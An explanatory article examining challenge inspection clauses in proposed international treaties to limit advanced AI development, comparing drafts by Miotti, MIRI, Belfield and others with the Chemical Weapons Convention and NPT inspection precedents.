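# Challenge inspection provisions in proposed international AI agreements

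## What a challenge inspection is and why AI proposals include one

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by international inspectors to a site where one state suspects another of breaking an agreement. The best-known version is in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), whose inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a number of international agreements to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and several of these proposals borrow the idea. No AI agreement with such a clause is in force, so the evidence on how one would work comes from draft text, the drafters' published reasoning, and the record of older treaties.

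A challenge inspection begins with a suspicion, and the suspected site may be undeclared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists challenge inspections as a possible addition to periodic visits and points to the OPCW as the model. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit on a schedule to check that a facility matches what its government declared. For AI, the facility would be a data centre. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency whose inspectors would pick chips or racks at random in the largest data centres and check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

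### Chips, thresholds and clusters

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and many proposals set a ceiling on that number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP. This text, the US–China draft, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and is a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as many FLOP.

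Chips differ in speed, so the draft counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links or work on the same job, so an owner could not avoid the rule by spreading machines across several rooms.

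The size of a cluster matters because a small one would take years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at full theoretical speed, so they would need two years, or four at a more realistic half speed. Ten thousand H100s would need 28 hours at full speed and a little over two days at half speed. The worry is therefore a large undeclared cluster, meaning a group of connected chips that a state should have reported but did not.

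### What monitoring of declared sites misses

Inspectors can monitor every declared data centre in a country and still learn nothing about undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues argue that this gap could cause an agreement to fail. In their view, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even a small share of the world's stock could be dangerous. They also expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding chips, so they do not think voluntary registration would be enough.

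Syria's account of its chemical weapons stockpile is a recent example of an incomplete declaration. In May 2026 the OPCW sent a team to check it. The team searched places that Syria had never declared and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Syrian authorities supported that search, but a challenge inspection is meant for cases where the government might not.

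The main argument for challenge inspections is that chips could be hidden in a building that nobody declared as a data centre. For that case, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that other states could watch purchases of the equipment that data centres need, and use challenge inspections to settle suspicions about particular addresses. If the chips are instead in a secret room of a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the building with its declared design, and satellites could look for unreported construction.

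Before a challenge inspection can take place, someone has to suspect a particular site. States would look for such sites partly with their national technical means, the treaty term for their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. A satellite can pick out a large building with heavy cooling and power equipment, but that is weak grounds for an accusation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that more than 80% of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI, and that there are hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centres. Some of them run classified government networks. Inspecting them all would be slow and politically difficult, but visiting one suspected site could establish whether it contains AI chips.

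A challenge inspection works only if someone has located the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspections, even combined with the other methods it lists, would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden if their operators keep good security. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting such "dark compute" a critical challenge, but also says that nobody has settled whether underwater sites could reach the scale needed to train a leading model.

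### How the Chemical Weapons Convention does it

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* lets a state that doubts another's compliance ask for clarification or demand an inspection. For clarification, the milder option, the state asks the other directly or through the Executive Council, the small body of member states that takes decisions under the treaty, and the other state must answer within 10 days. If the answer is inadequate, the state can ask for more, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the available information. States should try to resolve their doubts this way whenever possible, but they can demand an inspection without doing so.

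Any member state (the Requesting Party) may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location, declared or not, on the territory or under the control of another member (the inspected Party). The request must specify the suspected violation, the treaty provisions at issue and the information behind the suspicion. The Requesting Party sends it to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that it is complete and starts preparations. The inspected Party must allow the inspection.

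The Council can stop it, though the bar is high. Within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all the Council's members must vote against the inspection, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The two states concerned have no vote. If the Council is split, or simply does nothing, the team goes. (The US–China draft turns this round and requires both governments to approve.)

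Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The inspected Party learns of the request and the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry, usually an airport. All other deadlines are counted from that arrival.

| Latest time after the team's arrival in the country | Declared facility | Undeclared site, perimeter in dispute |
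|---|---|---|
| Inspected Party starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Team reaches a perimeter of the site | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| Final perimeter is fixed | 24 hours | 108 hours |
| Team gets access inside | 27 hours | 108 hours |
| Inspection ends, unless the inspected Party agrees to extend it | 111 hours | 192 hours |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a US Commerce Department guide to the procedure, has the same totals. Most of the difference between the columns comes from disputes over the site's perimeter. An inspected Party that does not accept the requested perimeter has 24 hours to propose another, which must enclose all of the first. It must bring the team to the proposed perimeter by hour 36. The two sides can then negotiate for up to 72 hours, and if they still disagree, the inspected Party's perimeter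 is used. Even then, the inspected Party must give access inside the requested perimeter by hour 108.

A hidden AI cluster would be undeclared, so the slower timetable under these rules would apply. Including the notice period, its operators could have five days between learning of the request and an inspector entering the building. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half that time.

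Moving the chips out would be harder. Once at the perimeter, the team watches the exits and may examine departing vehicles, though the inspected Party can limit what the team sees. The team may also take air and soil samples in a band 50 metres wide. But people leaving the site and their private cars are exempt from inspection. That exemption matters more for AI than for chemical bombs, because a trained model fits on a drive that one person can carry.

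Inside the site, inspections follow rules of managed access, which let the inspected Party protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The Party may remove papers, cover equipment, log computers off, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering every one, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It must still give the greatest access allowed by its constitutional rules on property rights and searches. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means, and it may not use these protections to conceal a violation.

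An AI treaty could not copy that list unchanged. Covering computers and logging them off are reasonable precautions at a chemical plant, but in a data centre the computers are what inspectors are there to examine. Drafters would have to work out which facts about a chip and its workload the inspectors need, and which a company or an army may keep secret.

No national of the Requesting Party or the inspected Party may serve on the team. The Requesting Party may send an observer. The inspected Party can refuse the observer, but the final report must then record the refusal. The team files a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The Council then considers the final report and decides whether a violation took place and whether the request was an abuse. If the request was an abuse, the Council considers whether the Requesting Party should bear some of the cost.

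### A right that no state has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the convention entered into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a note from the Director-General to the Executive Council in July of that year. The agency still prepares for one, and in May 2025 it had 13 inspectors practise complex scenarios in Slovakia with live chemical agents. But by the end of that month, 51 member states had not told the agency which point of entry a team should use, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the team could use, although the treaty requires both. Those gaps would hamper a team that has to leave within hours.

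There is no sign that any state has used the right since. States have instead requested clarification under Article IX. By July 2025, Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had sent such requests to Sudan, whose army is accused of using chemical weapons, as the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* records. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a joint request. Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote to the Council again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

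Sudan is the more telling case because the accusations concern particular sites and stockpiles. In 2025 the United States determined that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan the year before. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), delivered to the Council in March, it asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and munitions. On 23 November the OPCW's Director-General told the annual conference of member states that some of them had sought clarification under Article IX and that the Council was considering the matter, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sudan denies the allegations. Experts consulted by the Washington Post said that proving a weapons programme existed would require access to sites and witnesses, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Challenge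 inspections are meant to provide access to sites, but neither of the November reports mentions a request for one.

The OPCW has instead investigated through improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere. Drafters of AI agreements therefore have a model that is unusually complete on paper but has never been used in a real inspection. Nobody knows whether the 108-hour limit or the managed access rules would work against a government determined to hide something.

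### Where governments stand in December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and governments have not come close to adopting an inspection regime since. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members report to one another and arrange their own domestic oversight, but the treaty does not provide for on-site inspections.

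The United States and China have held talks on AI, but neither government has published terms for inspections of any kind. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

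## The first drafts and surveys, 2023 to 2024: inspections named but not designed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the earliest complete treaty texts on advanced AI. Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture, a London AI company, drafted it with the policy researcher Akash Wasil, though the current version carries only Miotti's name. Their Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence takes some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it omits the convention's challenge inspections. None of its 14 articles lets one state demand a visit to a site in another.

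The treaty would ban AI systems above a limit on training compute, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. States could not develop, transfer, possess or use such systems, whether for civilian or military purposes. The largest training runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP by 2024, so the ban would have covered models that companies were already selling. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit, which Miotti expects to fall as developers learn to do more with less compute. Each cut would make smaller clusters illegal, which would increase the number of buildings that could come under suspicion.

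### Self-reporting and a promise to negotiate

An inspection clause would belong in Article V, on monitoring and enforcement. In it, states promise to build whatever infrastructure the treaty needs and to report the amount and location of their "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. They accept that this reporting must make it possible to verify declared facilities and detect secret ones. They also recognise the need for a protocol "allowing for investigation by independent evaluators within their borders", and promise to negotiate one in good faith.

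The reporting duty applies to a "large concentration" of "advanced hardware", but Miotti doesn't say how many chips that means. The number largely determines who must report, because the definition of "advanced hardware" would cover practically every AI chip in a data centre. It includes any chip that someone could use to build an AI system above 10²¹ FLOP, and one H100 at full 16-bit speed performs that many operations in about 12 days. The treaty counts 32-bit operations, which take the chip longer, but an H100 would still qualify.

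Self-reporting also seems unlikely to expose a secret facility, since a government that hides a data centre will leave it out of the report. The reports would help only indirectly, by giving other states figures to compare with chip sales or satellite images. If the figures did not match, someone would still have to inspect the site.

The promised protocol might provide for that, but almost everything about it is undecided. The evaluators could be international inspectors or private auditors. They might come on a fixed schedule or at a day's notice, and other states might have no say in where they go. The negotiations have no deadline and no fallback if they fail.

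There is also no agency to employ the evaluators. In Article VI the parties promise to negotiate one, again in good faith and without a deadline. It would verify compliance, adjust the two compute limits, and research how to control very powerful AI. It could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Miotti is quite specific about the agency's power over the limits but gives it no power to enter a building.

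Suppose one party has satellite images of a warehouse in another party's territory and believes 10,000 undeclared H100s are running inside. Article VIII provides a hotline between leaders and obliges states to report suspected violations, so the first government can call the second and ask, but the second is not obliged to answer. Article II refers suspicions to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto coercive measures against itself. The same article requires every state to investigate credible threats, but does not give it the right to do so on another state's soil.

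The remaining option is Article XII, on disputes, which requires the two governments to consult each other and seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, in line with Article 33 of the UN Charter. Article 33 lists enquiry, a form of fact-finding, among those means, but the suspected government would have to agree to it. Article XII sets no timetable, not even a deadline for a reply like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The suspected government could also withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice, but it would have little need to, because the cluster could finish a banned training run long before the notice period ended.

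A whistleblower might supply evidence from inside the warehouse, and Article VIII requires states to protect whistleblowers. But the treaty defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the activity occurs or to a trusted international agency. Reporting to the state is useless if its government runs the project, and the agency does not exist until the parties agree to create it.

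### TAISC and *A Narrow Path*

Miotti also drew on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge, who now works at the campaign group ControlAI. According to the review of treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), TAISC would allow only an international body, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

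A single permitted laboratory would simplify an inspector's job. Under a licensing system, inspectors who find a large cluster must still establish whether its owner has permission for the work. Under TAISC, any training run above 10²³ FLOP outside the laboratory would be a violation. But the low limit would also make violations quicker to commit, because 1,000 H100s at full speed could reach it in 28 hours.

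In their discussion of verification, Scholefield and colleagues write that authorities could carry out routine or challenge inspections of computing providers and AI developers. They mention the OPCW for comparison but do not connect inspections with TAISC or any other treaty draft. They seem to have in mind national authorities overseeing companies in their own jurisdictions. Such visits could help a government enforce a treaty at home, but a challenge inspection has to work when the government itself is suspected of breaking the treaty.

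Bilge also lists an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, beside TAISC on a social media profile. The letter calls for falling compute limits, a joint safety laboratory, shared access to safe models and a "Compliance Commission". The one-line entry for the commission makes it responsible for monitoring compliance but does not mention inspections.

Miotti and Bilge then wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It begins with national laws and institutions, then moves to international institutions that can withstand rogue projects and rivalry between states, and ends with research on powerful AI that people can control. The executive summary promises an "international AI oversight system that does not collapse over time". It expects some states may try to develop AI in defiance of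 the rules, but it does not mention inspections.

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* criticizes the plan for mostly leaving aside the politics of enforcement. In China, one of its examples, the science ministry tends to enforce rules in campaigns, selectively and unevenly, and regulators may lack the independence to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. The critique finds a better model in China's civil nuclear sector, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections alongside Chinese regulators.

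China's acceptance of IAEA inspections is a useful precedent for routine inspections, but of little use for challenge inspections. The NPT does not oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including China, to accept IAEA inspections, and China chose which facilities to offer. Under an AI treaty with challenge inspections, China and the United States would have to agree to admit inspectors to places that neither had offered.

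### The survey of August 2024

Wasil returned to the subject with Tom Reed, Jack William Miller and Peter Barnett in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They reviewed the literature on AI governance and arms control, spoke informally with experts, and described ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. A state can use five of these on its own, including satellite images and customs records. Two rely on tracking or reporting features in the chips. The other three are on-site inspections of data centres, chip plants and AI developers.

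| Site | What inspectors would check | Ways to evade them | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power, approved chip models, security, training records, signs of tampering | Hide unauthorised hardware, doctor the logs | The host must agree and may gain time to hide violations; visits are intrusive and expensive |
| Chip plant | Number and type of chips, manufacturing machines, features that a treaty requires | Hide manufacturing capacity | Inspectors need rare expertise; trade secrets are at risk |
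| AI developer | Code, training records, safety tests, interviews with staff | Hide code or other intellectual property, or move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer | Developers can change or hide software quickly |

The basic check at a data centre is an inventory. Each AI chip could carry a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the state's declared list. To learn how the chips have been used, inspectors would read activity logs that show whether a chip ran only licensed code and stayed within agreed limits. This would take more preparation than the inventory because the chips would have to keep such logs. Wasil and colleagues therefore think inspections probably could not detect a forbidden training run without new hardware rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its later work also proposes that inspectors visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering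 and audit security.

Wasil and colleagues mention OPCW-style challenge inspections in only one sentence of the survey, at the end of the passage on data centres. It follows their discussion of periodic visits and continuous monitoring, in which inspectors stay at a facility all the time. They have already defined data centre inspections as visits to declared data centres, which excludes secret sites.

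The checklist would work differently at a secret site. Inspectors would have no declared inventory to compare with the chips, but they would hardly need one. A large group of AI chips in an undeclared building would itself be a violation, and counting them might be enough to prove it. The logs would be less useful, since anyone who hid a building could also fill it with chips that keep no logs.

Wasil and colleagues are also inconsistent about consent. Their abstract describes inspections as needing the suspected state's approval, but later in the text inspections need only an international agreement that includes that state. The difference is crucial for challenge inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention consent once, when they join. If a state can instead decide on each request, the request mainly serves to warn it. In their table of limitations, Wasil and colleagues assume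 that the host has this choice and warn that it could use the delay to conceal violations. As a remedy, they propose better evidence, such as whistleblower reports on what inspectors should look for. They do not propose a treaty rule removing the choice, which would address the problem more directly.

Most of the precedents in the survey come from declared sites as well. Under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year to count warheads and check that weapons had gone out of service. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material, and its inspectors check them for signs that someone has opened or moved a container. Either method could help check a known data centre.

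The closest precedent for a challenge inspection that Wasil and colleagues mention is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in their passage on chip plants. The treaty, which is not yet in force, would let a member request an inspection after a suspected nuclear explosion, and inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to vote for the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. Wasil and colleagues do not discuss which rule would suit AI, though the choice could decide whether inspectors ever reach a powerful state.

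Inspections of chip plants could help to show that chips are missing. Inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the newest chips, so their presence also indicates what kind of chip a plant can make. If a country's plants had produced far more chips than its data centres and exports accounted for, other states would have grounds for suspicion but would not yet know where any missing chips were.

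The survey suggests that inspectors could learn of a site from an insider's report or from a chip that automatically sends a signal when someone uses it in a forbidden way. Secret intelligence is harder to use because governments often cannot reveal its source, and Wasil and colleagues call it a poor foundation for open discussion between states. If an AI treaty copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection request must include the information behind it, governments would have to choose between exposing a source and dropping the request.

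A state could also try to avoid raising suspicion. It could put a data centre underground or inside a power plant and pump the heat into a large body of water. It could buy equipment through shell companies, use older or locally made chips, and limit the number of people who know about the project. The survey lists only practical methods of evasion like these. It does not include refusing entry or arguing about the perimeter until the training run is over, although a government could do either without hiding any chips.

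Wasil and colleagues leave these institutional questions to later researchers, who they say should examine what powers an international agency should have, how it would make decisions and how it would handle disputes over violations. They treat penalties as a separate subject, adding only that a small case of chip smuggling deserves a milder response than an illegal training run. They also recommend exercises in which one side devises ways to hide a data centre and the other tries to find it. They judge that the expertise to inspect data centres already exists and that the open question is what standards to require.

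### The case for settling inspections later

The best precedent for postponing the details is the NPT. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the 2025 text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the NPT left the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA. Countries could therefore sign the treaty before diplomats had worked out how to inspect every kind of reactor.

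There was a good practical reason to do the same for AI in 2023. It was far from clear what inspectors could check, so a treaty that fixed its methods then might have chosen the wrong ones. The technical picture has improved since. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need large investments in equipment. It estimates that, with a serious effort, states could be ready to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

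Postponement can also make a treaty easier to join. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), is built around this idea. States would first agree on common aims, then deal with particular problems in supporting protocols. States that could not yet accept foreign inspectors might still accept a framework and begin to work together.

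The NPT left less to later negotiation than Miotti's treaty does. Its Article III obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA checks on its nuclear material. The original members had to begin negotiating their agreements with the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. Miotti's treaty contains a promise to negotiate about investigations, but there is no agency to negotiate with and no deadline.

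Even with a deadline, the NPT's approach was slow. Iran joined in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974. North Korea joined in 1985 and did not conclude one until 1992. The following year the IAEA asked to visit two North Korean sites that had not been declared as nuclear facilities, a request close to a challenge inspection. North Korea refused, although its safeguards agreement was supposed to allow the visit, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. A delay of several years would be worse for AI, because a large cluster can complete a banned training run quickly.

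Under Miotti's treaty, the United States and China would give up their most capable AI systems and disclose where their chips are before finding out whether either could check on the other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* argues that states are much more likely to make agreements whose rules they can reliably verify. Postponing inspections would therefore also give a government that doubted its rival good reason not to sign.

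In the nuclear test talks of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted inspections in principle, which is about as far as the AI texts of 2023 and 2024 go, but disagreed about how many to allow and how they would work. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. So that summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests for which Washington had wanted inspectors.

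That partial ban was still worth having, and an AI treaty might likewise start with the violations that states can detect from outside, though these do not include hidden clusters. Miotti could reasonably have left the chip counts and logs to a later protocol. But better technology will not settle who may demand a visit or whether the other side may refuse, because those are political questions. The 2025 book draft settles both in *Article X*, with a vote on each request and a 24-hour deadline for access.

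## Proposals built on audits and routine inspection

Other proposals focus on how outsiders could check AI projects that governments already know about. Scholefield and colleagues ended their 2025 review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which lists challenge inspections as an option but has no rules for them. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA in a paper dated September 2024 and posted online in 2025. None of the steps he sets out towards the agency includes a right to demand a challenge inspection. Writing in the online journal Just Security in November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly proposed a model for governing the most advanced AI.

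### Safety institutes as auditors

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set a threshold of training compute that developers could cross only if they satisfied an AI safety institute. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up these public bodies since 2023 to test advanced models. An institute would test a model repeatedly during development, with access to at least part of its inner workings. If the institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to ensure that the developer paused. The idea first appeared in Time magazine in 2024, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025), a post from the Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the treaty's three authors work.

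Officially accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each uses. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models, and unlike TAISC it would not exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

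They leave the threshold to the institutes. The thresholds they review range from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti's treaty to 10²⁵ in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. The threshold determines how large a facility a cheating state would have to hide. About 230 H100s running at half their theoretical speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, while reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take about 23,000.

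Near the end of its provisions, the treaty lists ways to verify that states are complying, including customs and financial data, reports of chip sales, remote sensing, chip tracking and "on-site routine inspections or challenge inspections". Scholefield and colleagues add that having an international institution conduct the inspections could reduce suspicion between states and the potential for conflict. So they have inspections across borders in mind, which was unclear from the review itself.

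The proposal gives no state a right to a challenge inspection. It doesn't specify who may request one, how much notice the inspected state gets, what inspectors may see or what happens if the state refuses. Because the proposal uses "or" in its list, a treaty with only routine inspections would also fit its wording. Member states remain responsible for enforcing the rules, including any pause, so a government running a forbidden project would be responsible for stopping its own work.

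The audits depend on the same governments. Drawing on earlier research, Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, because those tests require deep access and security clearances. Institutes would therefore have to recognise one another's results, so the United States would rely on a Chinese body's report about a Chinese model, and China on an American body's report about an American model. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

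Foreign auditors, however, could have conflicts of interest. *AI needs trust* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that a verifier from a country with leading AI companies could go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on their rivals. It recommends Australia as a contributor to an international verification body because the country has no leading AI developers to favour, but concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust a US ally equally. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by keeping nationals of the requesting and inspected states off the inspection team. That rule would be harder to apply to AI inspections between the United States and China, because few other countries have people who know how a very large training cluster works.

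### Belfield's path to data centre audits

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how inspections could begin in five phases. Safety institutes first test the newest models, then share data and methods through their international network. Governments next use AI summits to turn the results into common standards, which Belfield calls safeguards. Monitoring comes fourth and starts with light checks, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised. The agency could also try remote methods that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing. Inspectors enter data centres only in the fifth phase, on a trial basis.

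Belfield expects progress to be slow, because it was slow for nuclear power, and says his proposed institutions may take years or decades to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Its model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, came about 13 years after the agency's founding. Belfield describes IAEA-style inspections, including interviews with scientists and staff, as a long-term goal.

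Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. He cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol to the convention because it feared losing commercial secrets, and the convention still has no inspectorate. AI companies would have similar worries about their models and training methods, but his proposed random checks for tampered chips or racks would not require inspectors to look at the models.

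Random checks of this kind can be quite effective. If an operator has tampered with 1% of the racks in a very large data centre, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An operator who wanted to divert enough chips for a large training run would probably have to tamper with more than 1%. But the calculation assumes that inspectors could pick any of the racks, and they cannot pick one in a building that is missing from their list.

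None of the five phases would allow one government to send inspectors to a suspected site in another country, and the suspected country might not be a member anyway. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the US and China are generally hostile to each other, China objects to American controls on chip exports, and the US and its allies fear Chinese espionage. An agency without China could still set standards for the leading AI companies, but it could do little about the mutual suspicion that challenge inspections are meant to address.

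A second treaty, Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, would penalize noncompliance. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state could regain access by returning to compliance. Only a small group would have to take part, because the companies that make the chips and the machines used to produce them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile, since new generations make old ones uncompetitive within months or years.

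That gives a country that depends on imports a strong reason to cooperate. The threat to China is weaker because existing export controls already cut it off from the best chips and it makes its own AI chips. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer China a way to get the restrictions loosened, which the present controls do not.

### The case for starting with audits

The best argument for audits is that the most powerful AI systems come from well-known companies, in data centres that are easy to find. An auditor who visits regularly might notice if one of these companies trains a dangerous model or lets someone steal it, while a right to inspect secret sites would not help. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is mainly a response to this danger, so it would be unfair to judge it only by how well it catches secret projects.

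Audits are also useful from the first day, even if nobody cheats. By the end of 2024, British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic without a treaty. The Lowy Institute proposes voluntary pilots in Australia, which has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. Operators would install monitoring equipment and let researchers in. One early result is that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing, and working data centres would be a good place to test how reliable this is. By contrast, the right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has gone unused for decades. It may still have deterred violations, but that is hard to show.

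Governments can also accept visits to declared sites more easily, because they can prepare for them, agree in advance what inspectors will see and keep them away from military facilities. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites and other national technical means. Audits might build enough trust for more intrusive visits later. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), researchers from China and several Western countries, similarly argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate.

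Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later, they argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy such systems in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

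If restraint is in both governments' interest, an agreement needs less policing, and audits might be enough. Whether restraint is rational depends partly on what each government believes about the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values mutual restraint at 4 points, racing ahead alone at 3, a race between both countries at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing ahead alone is worth 5 points instead, it should race whatever its rival does, unless it expects to be caught and penalized.

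Audits of known sites can raise a government's confidence in its rival, but may not raise it enough if the government believes the rival also has a secret site. The Lowy Institute similarly argues that under any agreement to slow AI development, a signatory that cannot check on the others has reason to assume they are cheating and to cheat as well.

Reports and audits do not by themselves let one government decide where another's auditors go. An agreement would need separate rules giving someone the authority to open an investigation at a site that no company had reported, and to impose a sanction for any violation found.

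### When a state hides a facility

Routine inspections did not uncover Iraq's large secret uranium enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding any missing. They did their job properly, but it was limited to accounting for what Iraq had declared. Inspectors discovered the programme after the war and found that some of the work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

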